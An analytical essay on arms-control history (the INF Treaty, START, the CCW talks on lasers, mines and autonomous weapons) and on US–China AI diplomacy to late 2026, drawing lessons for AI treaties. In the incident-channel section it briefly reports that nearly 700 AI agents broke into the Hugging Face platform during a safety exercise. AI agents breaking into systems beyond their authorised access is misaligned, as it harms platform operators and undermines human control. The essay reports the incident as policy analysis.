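In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a new intermediate-range nuclear missile that could hit any city in Western Europe but not most of the United States. NATO responded by deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe from 1983. The Pershings could hit Soviet targets within minutes. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, called them "a gun pressed to our temple", according to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*.

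President Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both countries give up this whole class of missiles. In 1983 he began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted such defences, but Reagan's administration adopted a "broad interpretation" that allowed testing in space (Nazarkin, 2021, *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*). Gorbachev feared that SDI would let the United States strike first from space.

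In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in stages. The Soviet General Staff had written the plan, and Savranskaya and Blanton report that its drafters saw almost no chance that the United States would accept it. Reagan took it seriously, but most of his allies and much of his government opposed abolition. His reply dealt only with the intermediate-range missiles.

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. Gorbachev offered to cut long-range, or strategic, weapons by half and to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Each side would keep only 100 warheads on such missiles, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States. He also dropped the demand that British and French weapons count towards the limits. In return, he wanted both countries to keep to the ABM Treaty and the United States to confine SDI research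 to the laboratory. Reagan would not accept the restriction on SDI, and the summit ended without agreement.

Reagan later complained that the Soviet side had tied every kind of reduction into one package aimed at killing SDI, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. He considered this a step backward because the leaders had agreed at their first summit in 1985 to speed up work on an interim agreement about intermediate-range missiles.

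Two days after Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, that the offers made there were so large that only agreement on all of them could guarantee Soviet security. *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), a set of notes in the National Security Archive, records that he wanted "only the package". His colleague Yegor Ligachev said he had considered separating the intermediate-range missiles from the package but decided that "Europe would slip away". He presumably meant that West Europeans would stop pressing Washington about SDI once the missiles near them were gone, which fits the pressure-relief claim.

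Gorbachev reminded the meeting that the package had been meant either to produce an agreement or to expose the American position to the world. A government can gain publicity from a generous offer even when it expects the other side to refuse, so the size of an offer is a poor guide to whether a deal is near.

### Why Gorbachev untied the missiles

The Soviet government kept to the package for four months. In early February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow and told the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, that the two sides could make progress only by negotiating each issue separately. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov said much the same at a forum in Moscow that winter.

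The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) describes a memorandum of 25 February in which Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued for untying the package. His main reasons came from American politics. A scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, hardliners were influential in his administration, and he had less than two years left in office. If Gorbachev wanted any arms agreement with Reagan, he needed a new initiative soon. Yakovlev also wanted good news for European audiences, because the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing after a pause. The Politburo agreed the next day.

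Soviet leaders had also become less afraid of SDI. Savranskaya and Blanton attribute this partly to Soviet scientists who doubted it would ever work and partly to the trust built at the two summits. Moscow therefore had less reason to hold up the missile agreement to get limits on SDI.

Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February. In a statement reproduced in Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987), the Soviet Union noted that Western governments had often said a separate agreement on these missiles would be easy, and invited them to "prove it by deeds". It still tied any agreement on strategic weapons to keeping weapons out of space. Los Angeles Times' *Several European Nations Applaud Soviet Missile Offer* (1987) reported that West Germany's foreign minister said the offer removed "the main obstacle" to an accord. Reagan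 welcomed the offer on 3 March.

Moscow faced further demands after dropping the package. In April George Shultz, the American secretary of state, pressed for the treaty to cover shorter-range missiles too, including the new Soviet Oka. The Soviet military had tested the Oka only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's planned limit of 500, although internal papers show that a modified version could fly up to 600. Gorbachev gave way at a meeting that Akhromeyev joined only after the discussion had moved on to strategic weapons. Because he had attended, press reports the next day gave the impression that the marshal had approved.

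The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov and other opponents.

### What the intermediate-range missile treaty required

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force in June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were based. The National Security Archive gives the number of missiles destroyed.

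| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did, but the American missiles could reach Soviet territory in minutes, while the Soviet missiles could not do the same to the United States. Judging a bargain by counting what each side gives up can therefore be misleading.

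The 1987 treaty allowed each country's inspectors to visit the other's declared missile sites at short notice, watch the missiles being destroyed, and stay outside one of the other's missile factories for up to thirteen years. In 1963 Khrushchev would not accept more than three inspections a year for a test ban, but by 1987 the Soviet side was offering more inspection than Washington wanted. When Akhromeyev proposed that the planned strategic treaty include inspections to count the weapons on each bomber, the American negotiator Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

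The complete ban also made it easier to check compliance. Under a limit of 100 missiles, inspectors would have had to work out whether one they found was the 101st. Once the two countries had destroyed all their missiles of the banned type, any such missile was a violation.

### From the 1987 treaty to the 1991 strategic arms treaty

Gorbachev had split intermediate-range missiles from the package to get a larger agreement sooner. He hoped to sign a treaty halving strategic weapons, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), before Reagan left office. At the Washington summit, the two leaders told their negotiators to try to finish it in time for their next meeting, in the first half of 1988.

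They missed that date, mainly because START was still tied to missile defence. Frank Carlucci, the American defence secretary, told Akhromeyev in Washington that Congress would reject any strategic treaty, however good, if people said it undermined SDI. Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Moscow in May 1988 without resolving their differences.

The INF Treaty may also have caused some delay. *Geneva to Moscow*, a history of the summits from 1985 to 1988, says a military backlash against the treaty in both capitals slowed work on START. The Soviet backlash is easy to believe, since officers who had lost the Oka had reason to resist further concessions. In the United States, Kissinger and former President Nixon criticised the treaty for removing nuclear weapons from Europe while the Soviet Union kept its advantage in conventional forces.

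The Soviet Union split the package again in September 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Gorbachev to Meet Next Year* reported that its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said Moscow would sign START even without an agreement on weapons in space, but still insisted that both sides observe the ABM Treaty. The two governments disagreed about how much he had conceded. By then SDI had run into financial and technical trouble, so Moscow again seems to have given up a demand after the demand had lost much of its value.

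Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START on 31 July 1991. It cut the two countries' strategic warheads by roughly a third, less than the 50 percent cut Gorbachev had offered at Reykjavik.

The INF Treaty supports the trust-building claim better than the other Cold War cases discussed so far. START's inspectors reused methods from the INF Treaty, and American monitors stayed at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk under the new treaty. Reagan said in 1987 that the inspections had "far-reaching implications" for the talks on long-range weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treaty Fears Groundless, Reagan Says*. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviet position on verification had come to symbolise a new trust that made further arms control possible.

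START may have been possible without the INF Treaty, since the same Soviet leader wanted both and the Cold War was ending. START also had to wait until Moscow stopped tying it to missile defence, which inspections alone could not achieve. But Gorbachev got the INF Treaty, and most of a method for verifying START, only after he separated intermediate-range missiles from the package.

### Why the successors came at such different speeds

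Timing explains part of the difference. Governments concluded START and the Chemical Weapons Convention within eighteen months of each other, during a broad improvement in relations between Washington and Moscow. The INF Treaty was part of that improvement, but the biological convention came in the middle of the Cold War, so the chemical convention had to wait until relations improved. Negotiators who split a package in 1972 would probably have faced a long wait whatever they wrote into the first agreement.

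The agreements also differed in how much each government could learn about the other. American inspectors could see Soviet missiles being destroyed under the INF Treaty, which gave Washington more reason each month to trust Soviet promises. Under the biological convention, outsiders could hardly tell an honest party from a cheating one. Any trust it built was misplaced, and when Soviet cheating was revealed, Western governments had reason to doubt other Soviet declarations, including those about chemical weapons. An unverified agreement on AI could damage trust in a similar way if one side later discovered a hidden programme.

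A written promise seems to have mattered less. Article IX of the biological convention bound its parties to negotiate a chemical ban, and they took two decades. The INF Treaty contained no such duty for strategic weapons, but negotiators in Geneva already had a draft treaty on them and an instruction from both leaders to finish it. Article IX gave countries a legal basis for complaining at review conferences, but it could not make the superpowers want to give up weapons their armies still relied on. A similar clause in an AI treaty would probably be no stronger.

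After December 1987, by contrast, the leader of one superpower still wanted the harder agreement badly enough to make further concessions. He did not depend on the European protest movement that had campaigned against the missiles, so it mattered less if that movement lost interest once the missiles were gone. In the chemical weapons talks, most of the countries that pushed hardest in the 1970s had little to give up. The exception was the Soviet Union, whose sincerity is doubtful given its biological weapons program at the time.

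Both cases suggest splitting a package when the harder issue is blocking agreement on the rest and the other side will not make concessions to resolve it. Withholding the missile treaty did not persuade Reagan to restrict SDI, and there is little sign that withholding the biological ban would have persuaded anyone to destroy chemical weapons. For AI, this favours agreeing a rule on nuclear launch without waiting for a limit on self-copying systems, unless threatening to withhold the launch rule would be likely to secure that limit. But negotiators could not expect a second agreement to follow as quickly as START did, because Reagan also wanted strategic reductions, whereas the American government in late 2026 has shown no sign of wanting the harder AI limits.

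## Autonomous weapons talks and the earlier bans on lasers and mines, 1980–2026

Governments designed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 to restrict one kind of weapon at a time. Under the convention, they have since banned blinding lasers, failed to agree on a landmine ban, and spent thirteen years discussing autonomous weapons. All three subjects were narrow and fell under the same consensus rule, so comparing them helps show when the piecemeal approach works.

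### An umbrella treaty with separate protocols

The convention's limits are all in its protocols. The first three, adopted with the convention, cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons such as napalm, and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. Governments added protocols on blinding lasers in 1995 and on unexploded munitions in 2003. To join, a country must accept at least two protocols of its choice.

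A government that dislikes a proposed protocol can therefore either block it or let the others adopt it and stay out.

### Lasers and landmines at the same conference

The parties took up lasers and landmines at a review conference in Vienna in the autumn of 1995. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a few countries had developed models that could destroy a soldier's eyesight from far away. A Chinese company was offering one for sale that year. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had been pressing for a ban since the 1980s. The United States resisted until September 1995, when the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind permanently. The conference adopted the ban the following month.

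The laser protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not ban developing or making them, and it allows blinding as a side effect of other military uses of lasers, such as attacks on an enemy's gunsights. Armies could therefore keep nearly every laser they relied on. No army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since the protocol was adopted. The ban may be part of the reason, but few generals seem to have wanted the weapon much anyway.

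The same delegates could not agree on landmines in Vienna and met again in Geneva in 1996. Armies had laid mines for decades and held tens of millions of them. The protocol the delegates agreed on that May restricted mines rather than banning them. It required anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and those laid outside marked and guarded areas to self-destruct within 30 days. Governments could delay some of these requirements for nine years.

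The talks make an unusually good comparison because they had the same forum, the same voting rule and most of the same delegates. They differed mainly in how much armies would have to give up.

### The Ottawa ban on landmines

Dozens of governments wanted a full ban on anti-personnel mines, and a campaign of charities and veterans' groups had been demanding one since 1992. As the Geneva talks ended, Canada said it would host a meeting for like-minded countries. At that meeting in October 1996, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy surprised the delegates by inviting them back to sign a treaty by the end of 1997.

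Governments negotiated the mine ban treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States took part and asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, gives each party four years to destroy its stocks, and forbids reservations.

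The weak 1996 mines protocol clearly did not relieve the pressure for a ban. Unlike the Partial Test Ban, which removed most of the fallout, it left mines killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, and campaigners could still point to those victims. It is less certain that the protocol increased demand for a ban, since demand was already growing. It probably helped the campaign mainly by convincing governments that they would not get a ban by waiting for consensus.

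The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt and both Koreas stayed out of the Ottawa treaty, and some of them held the largest stockpiles of anti-personnel mines. Even so, the countries that joined destroyed more than 50 million mines, and the open trade in them almost stopped. The United States has hardly used these mines since 1991, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

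Russia, which never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. The ban restrained many countries for a quarter of a century without the most heavily armed states, but several of the most exposed members gave it up when they began to fear invasion by a country outside it.

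### What governments asked the experts to do, 2013–2026

In 2013 the parties to the convention asked their chair to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons. As Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, experts met in each of the next three years, and the parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The table shows how its task changed. The wording for 2021 and 2023 comes from United Nations documents (2022, 2025).

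| Year of decision | What the parties asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the subject in informal meetings |
| 2016 | Meet as a formal group |
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and recommend its legal form in 2028 |

The experts' task became more specific with each mandate, but none of these mandates included negotiating a treaty. At the 2021 conference, the United States said it preferred a non-binding text, which it thought would clarify existing international law. Russia did not want to commit itself in advance, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Governments could agree only to reaffirm principles from 2019, including one that humans remain responsible for the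 use of these weapons.

Most other governments kept asking for more. The UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, first voted on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 countries in favour and four against. A year later it passed another resolution by 166 votes to 3, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports. That resolution led to a meeting in New York in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended. In September 2025, 42 states said in Geneva that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70.

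The weak mandates of 2021 and 2023 evidently did not reduce other governments' demand for a treaty, but they used up time. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the 2023 mandate committed the parties to three more years of work, at ten days of meetings a year, without negotiating a treaty. Guterres and the ICRC had just asked for a finished treaty by 2026. A narrow process can therefore delay a stronger agreement even while support for that agreement grows.

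The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It set out elements of a possible agreement but left open whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but reported record support for negotiating binding rules.

### Three proposals for the next mandate

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a new protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that negotiators would meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft that year. The seven governments did not say what the protocol should ban, and left the negotiators to build on the experts' report.

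Early that month the United States instead proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, offered a compromise on timing. Under his draft, negotiators would have fifteen days in each of the next two years and would be asked to produce a protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

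Six days later, 163 countries in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Three countries had opposed the 2024 resolution, which asked only for consultations, and the United States and Israel were not among them.

China was one of nine countries that abstained. It says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations considers this position deliberately ambiguous. China has not had to clarify it because Russia and the United States have blocked such an agreement.

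### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The conference opened on 16 November and stalled almost at once. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, so delegates could not adopt an agenda. Campaigners quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* said Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The dispute pushed much of the week's work into closed meetings, and the parties never reviewed the convention, which was the purpose of the conference.

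Mother Jones reported that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Schialer's proposal had clear majority support early in the week. Delegates then weakened it, according to Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty.

1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. One alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate".
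2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which would mostly restate existing law. Few people in the room seemed to know what that meant, since the convention is already a framework.
3. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the commitment to a protocol and settled for an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
4. At about two in the morning, the text said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer said whether the instrument would be binding.
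5. Russia reportedly still objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the majority may have gained nothing by giving up the binding form, because Russia could not have agreed that night to any wording that contained "negotiate".

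Under the final mandate, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working on an instrument about how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and on other possible measures. They will then recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

### Whether the new mandate was progress

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), she said the way to a binding agreement was "still open" and urged governments to make the instrument as strong as possible. She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of the year. In The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, a diplomat from a country that supports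 new laws said the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

Campaigners mainly saw delay. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", the Los Angeles Times reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States had got what they wanted, a process that carries no commitment and lets either country veto a binding rule.

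Løvold's conclusion goes a little too far. Washington had asked for five years and a non-binding text, but the parties set a two-year schedule and left the legal form open. Nakamitsu can also point out that the parties have asked for an actual instrument for the first time. But the campaigners are right that the consensus rule is the main obstacle. The experts need consensus to recommend a binding protocol in 2028, and the parties would then need consensus to adopt it. Nothing in the mandate gives Moscow or Washington a new reason to agree. Unless one of them changes its policy, the most likely result is a non-binding text or another extension.

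### Why a narrow subject still stalled

Autonomous weapons are a narrower subject than AI, and far narrower than the oceans, but limiting them would require armed forces to give up something they increasingly use. According to Mother Jones, many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack. Activists say that drones able to choose their own targets have been used in a few places, though not yet widely. Governments banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them, and doing the same for autonomous weapons gets harder with each year that talks continue.

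The autonomous weapons talks also involve several separate disputes. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. A government might accept the first ban and refuse the second. For the laser protocol, by contrast, governments had to define only one effect on the human eye.

Negotiators also had little to trade. The seven governments that proposed negotiations offered Russia no concession on another subject, and the convention's agenda left them few concessions to offer. They could only weaken their own proposal, which they did several times in one night. A wider package might have given them something else to offer, but it is hard to think of anything within a UN conference's power that would have persuaded Russia during its war in Ukraine.

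Other disputes entered the talks even though the agenda was narrow. An argument over observers took up the first days of the conference, and it had more to do with Ukraine than with how to define an autonomous weapon. Under a consensus rule, a government can delay the main decision by blocking any procedural one.

Russia could have declined to join a protocol but blocked it instead, probably because a protocol would affect Russia anyway. A text setting out what existing humanitarian law requires could influence how courts and other governments judge countries that haven't joined, and a ban could stigmatize the weapon, as the Ottawa treaty did with mines. Russia's resistance is therefore some evidence that a treaty would matter even if Russia stayed out.

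### Negotiating outside the convention

Countries that want a treaty could repeat what Canada did in 1996 or ask the General Assembly to start negotiations. Either way, a single government could no longer block the text. Human Rights Watch (2022) argued for moving the talks out of the convention, which it considered unlikely to produce a treaty because its parties lacked a common purpose and depended on consensus.

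Campaigners have predicted this move for years. Human Rights Watch (2019) warned delegates that willing states would take another path if the talks remained "all talk and no action". After the 2021 conference failed, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hoped that treaty negotiations would start elsewhere in 2022. They did not, and the campaign again urged governments to use other forums in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023). The General Assembly has since held consultations, but not negotiations. A threat to leave gives the majority leverage only if the blocking states believe it, and after seven years they have little reason to.

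Supporters of a treaty have stayed in the current forum mainly because they want the treaty to bind the countries that build these weapons. A treaty from another forum would probably begin without the United States, Russia and Israel. India, which Human Rights Watch (2025) lists among the countries that have repeatedly blocked negotiations, might stay out too. An agreement between two governments, such as the understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions, also avoids the consensus rule, but it does not bind other countries.

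The example of landmines also applies only in part. Anyone who finds a mine can see what it is, and its victims are proof that someone laid it. A drone that waits for a person to approve each strike can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can remove the need for approval. Outsiders would find it much harder to shame a government for breaking the rule, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less influence on non-members than the mine ban has had.

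Even so, the case for starting outside the Geneva talks is fairly strong. Most of the governments that want rules could bind themselves, agree on definitions, and have a text ready if the United States or Russia changed its position. They could also continue the Geneva talks, just as the 1996 mines protocol and the Ottawa treaty have both been in force since 1999. The main risk is that a country facing an enemy with autonomous weapons would refuse to join, or would leave when it felt threatened, as several of Russia's neighbours left the mine ban.

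No government appears to have announced such negotiations in the two weeks after the conference. That is too short a time to rule them out, since Canada took five months to hold its first meeting after the mines talks ended in 1996.

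## United States–China agreements on AI, 2024–2026

An agreement between the United States and China alone would avoid the veto that held up the autonomous weapons talks and still cover the leading AI developers. The two governments have announced four small steps since 2024, some of which only one of them has confirmed.

| Date | What both governments announced | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
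| November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| May 2026 | Talks on AI | The talks would keep powerful models from non-state actors (United States) |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents and further talks | |
| November 2026 | No specific step | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI (United States) |

### The Geneva meeting and the nuclear statement of 2024

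Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI risks, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the delegations as badly matched. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. McGuire writes that the Americans outlined the greatest shared risks while the Chinese diplomats complained about export controls on AI chips. He concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander put more of the blame on the choice of delegates.

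In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each already thought wise. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so AI could still help to detect an attack or advise on a response.

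The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. It did not release the model publicly, but let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use it to strengthen their defences. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as hype or a pretext for restricting access. They later began to worry that American firms would build powerful hacking tools while Chinese networks stayed exposed. That worry gave Beijing a reason of its own to want talks.

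President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments, but did not name any topics. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that talks could start within four to eight weeks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, but does not mention AI.

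The talks took about four months to start. On 19 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing on AI since May. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held the first dialogue shortly before Xi's visit to Washington later that month.

### The incident channel of September 2026

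*‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" and Trump resisted new curbs. The White House published the meeting's results late the next day. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists two on AI. The governments would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and meet again by November. They would also open a communication channel for AI incidents.

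The US and Chinese governments both announced an AI safety channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel is therefore the best documented of the 2026 steps, but it may be less settled than the White House suggested. Two months later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore a way for the two governments to notify each other, with its scope and operation still unclear.

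### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026

On 10 November, ahead of the two sides' next meeting at a Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government appears to have published any results.

Six days later, the Trump administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi nevertheless met for an hour on 19 November. In its published account of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention the chips.

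The main result is known only from Bessent, who said in a television interview on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The closest Chinese wording is from the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention armed forces.

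Bessent also gave two versions of the rule. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, but the second would probably allow it. Neither government has said which actions are major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear how much a human must do, since an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is "involved" in the decision. On the day Bessent gave the interview, the United States was in Geneva opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

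Trump's remarks that week are hard to reconcile. On 19 November he told the leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). The next day, back in Washington, he said the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reported that he gave no details about the guardrails or when the two sides would negotiate them. He may object mainly to rules that countries besides the United States and China help to write. If so, Washington might accept a limit negotiated with Beijing that it would reject at the United Nations, although his opposition to "anything to control" AI would seem to cover both.

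The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Trade may well dominate, since their tariff truce ends on 10 January. By July, Washington had also cut back the wider G20 agenda. It saw the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet, Patrick reported that month in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026).

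### What the incident channel still lacks

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, what was still missing. Both governments would first need rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a notification. Such a break-in has already happened in the United States, where nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

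Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution instead expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command. These definitions would lead to very different numbers of calls. For example, the Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's.

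Shortly after the Geneva meeting, Ruhl (2024) had proposed a fuller arrangement in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, modeled partly on the 1963 Hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. In the 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents and planned missile launches.

| | 1963 Hotline | Ruhl's proposal | AI incident channel, late 2026 |
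|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Set out in an annex | A new line or the existing hotlines | No public details |
| When to use it | In an emergency, as each leader saw fit | AI incidents, and possibly large training runs and new AI-enabled military systems | No public threshold |
| Reports from companies | Not needed | Builds on an American reporting order of 2023 | Still needed in both countries, according to Triolo |

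The 1963 Hotline could work without an agreement on which events required a call because the governments owned the weapons. A president would know about a missile accident before deciding whether to call Moscow. An AI incident is likely to begin inside a company, which may not notice it at first and has commercial reasons to keep quiet. A channel between governments is little use if neither government knows what has happened. Ruhl could assume that American companies would report their large training runs, but in January 2025 Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required those reports.

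A hotline also works only if the other side answers. The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a military one since 2008. Ruhl says American officials reportedly used the military line in 2020 to reassure China that no attack was coming, but that China has ignored such lines in other crises, including the spy balloon incident of 2023. He treats this as a reason to practise using hotlines. It is at least as good a reason to specify in writing when a government must use one, which the 1963 memorandum did not do.

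### The dispute over chip export controls

McGuire agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, that AI safety talks should not cover export controls, but for different reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from both governments to share methods for testing models and reducing a few technical risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks or weapons, without either side trading concessions. They oppose offering China better chips if it restricts its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They think red lines might follow, but only after slow confidence-building, so their plan depends on the claim that this kind of cooperation builds trust.

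Their approach lets the two sides start without trusting each other. But it can produce only the limits that each government would accept alone, as with the nuclear statement. If China thinks a ban on self-copying systems would put it at a disadvantage, shared testing methods could change its mind only by convincing it that such systems are more dangerous than it thought. That is possible, since Mythos seems to have changed official thinking in Beijing within weeks.

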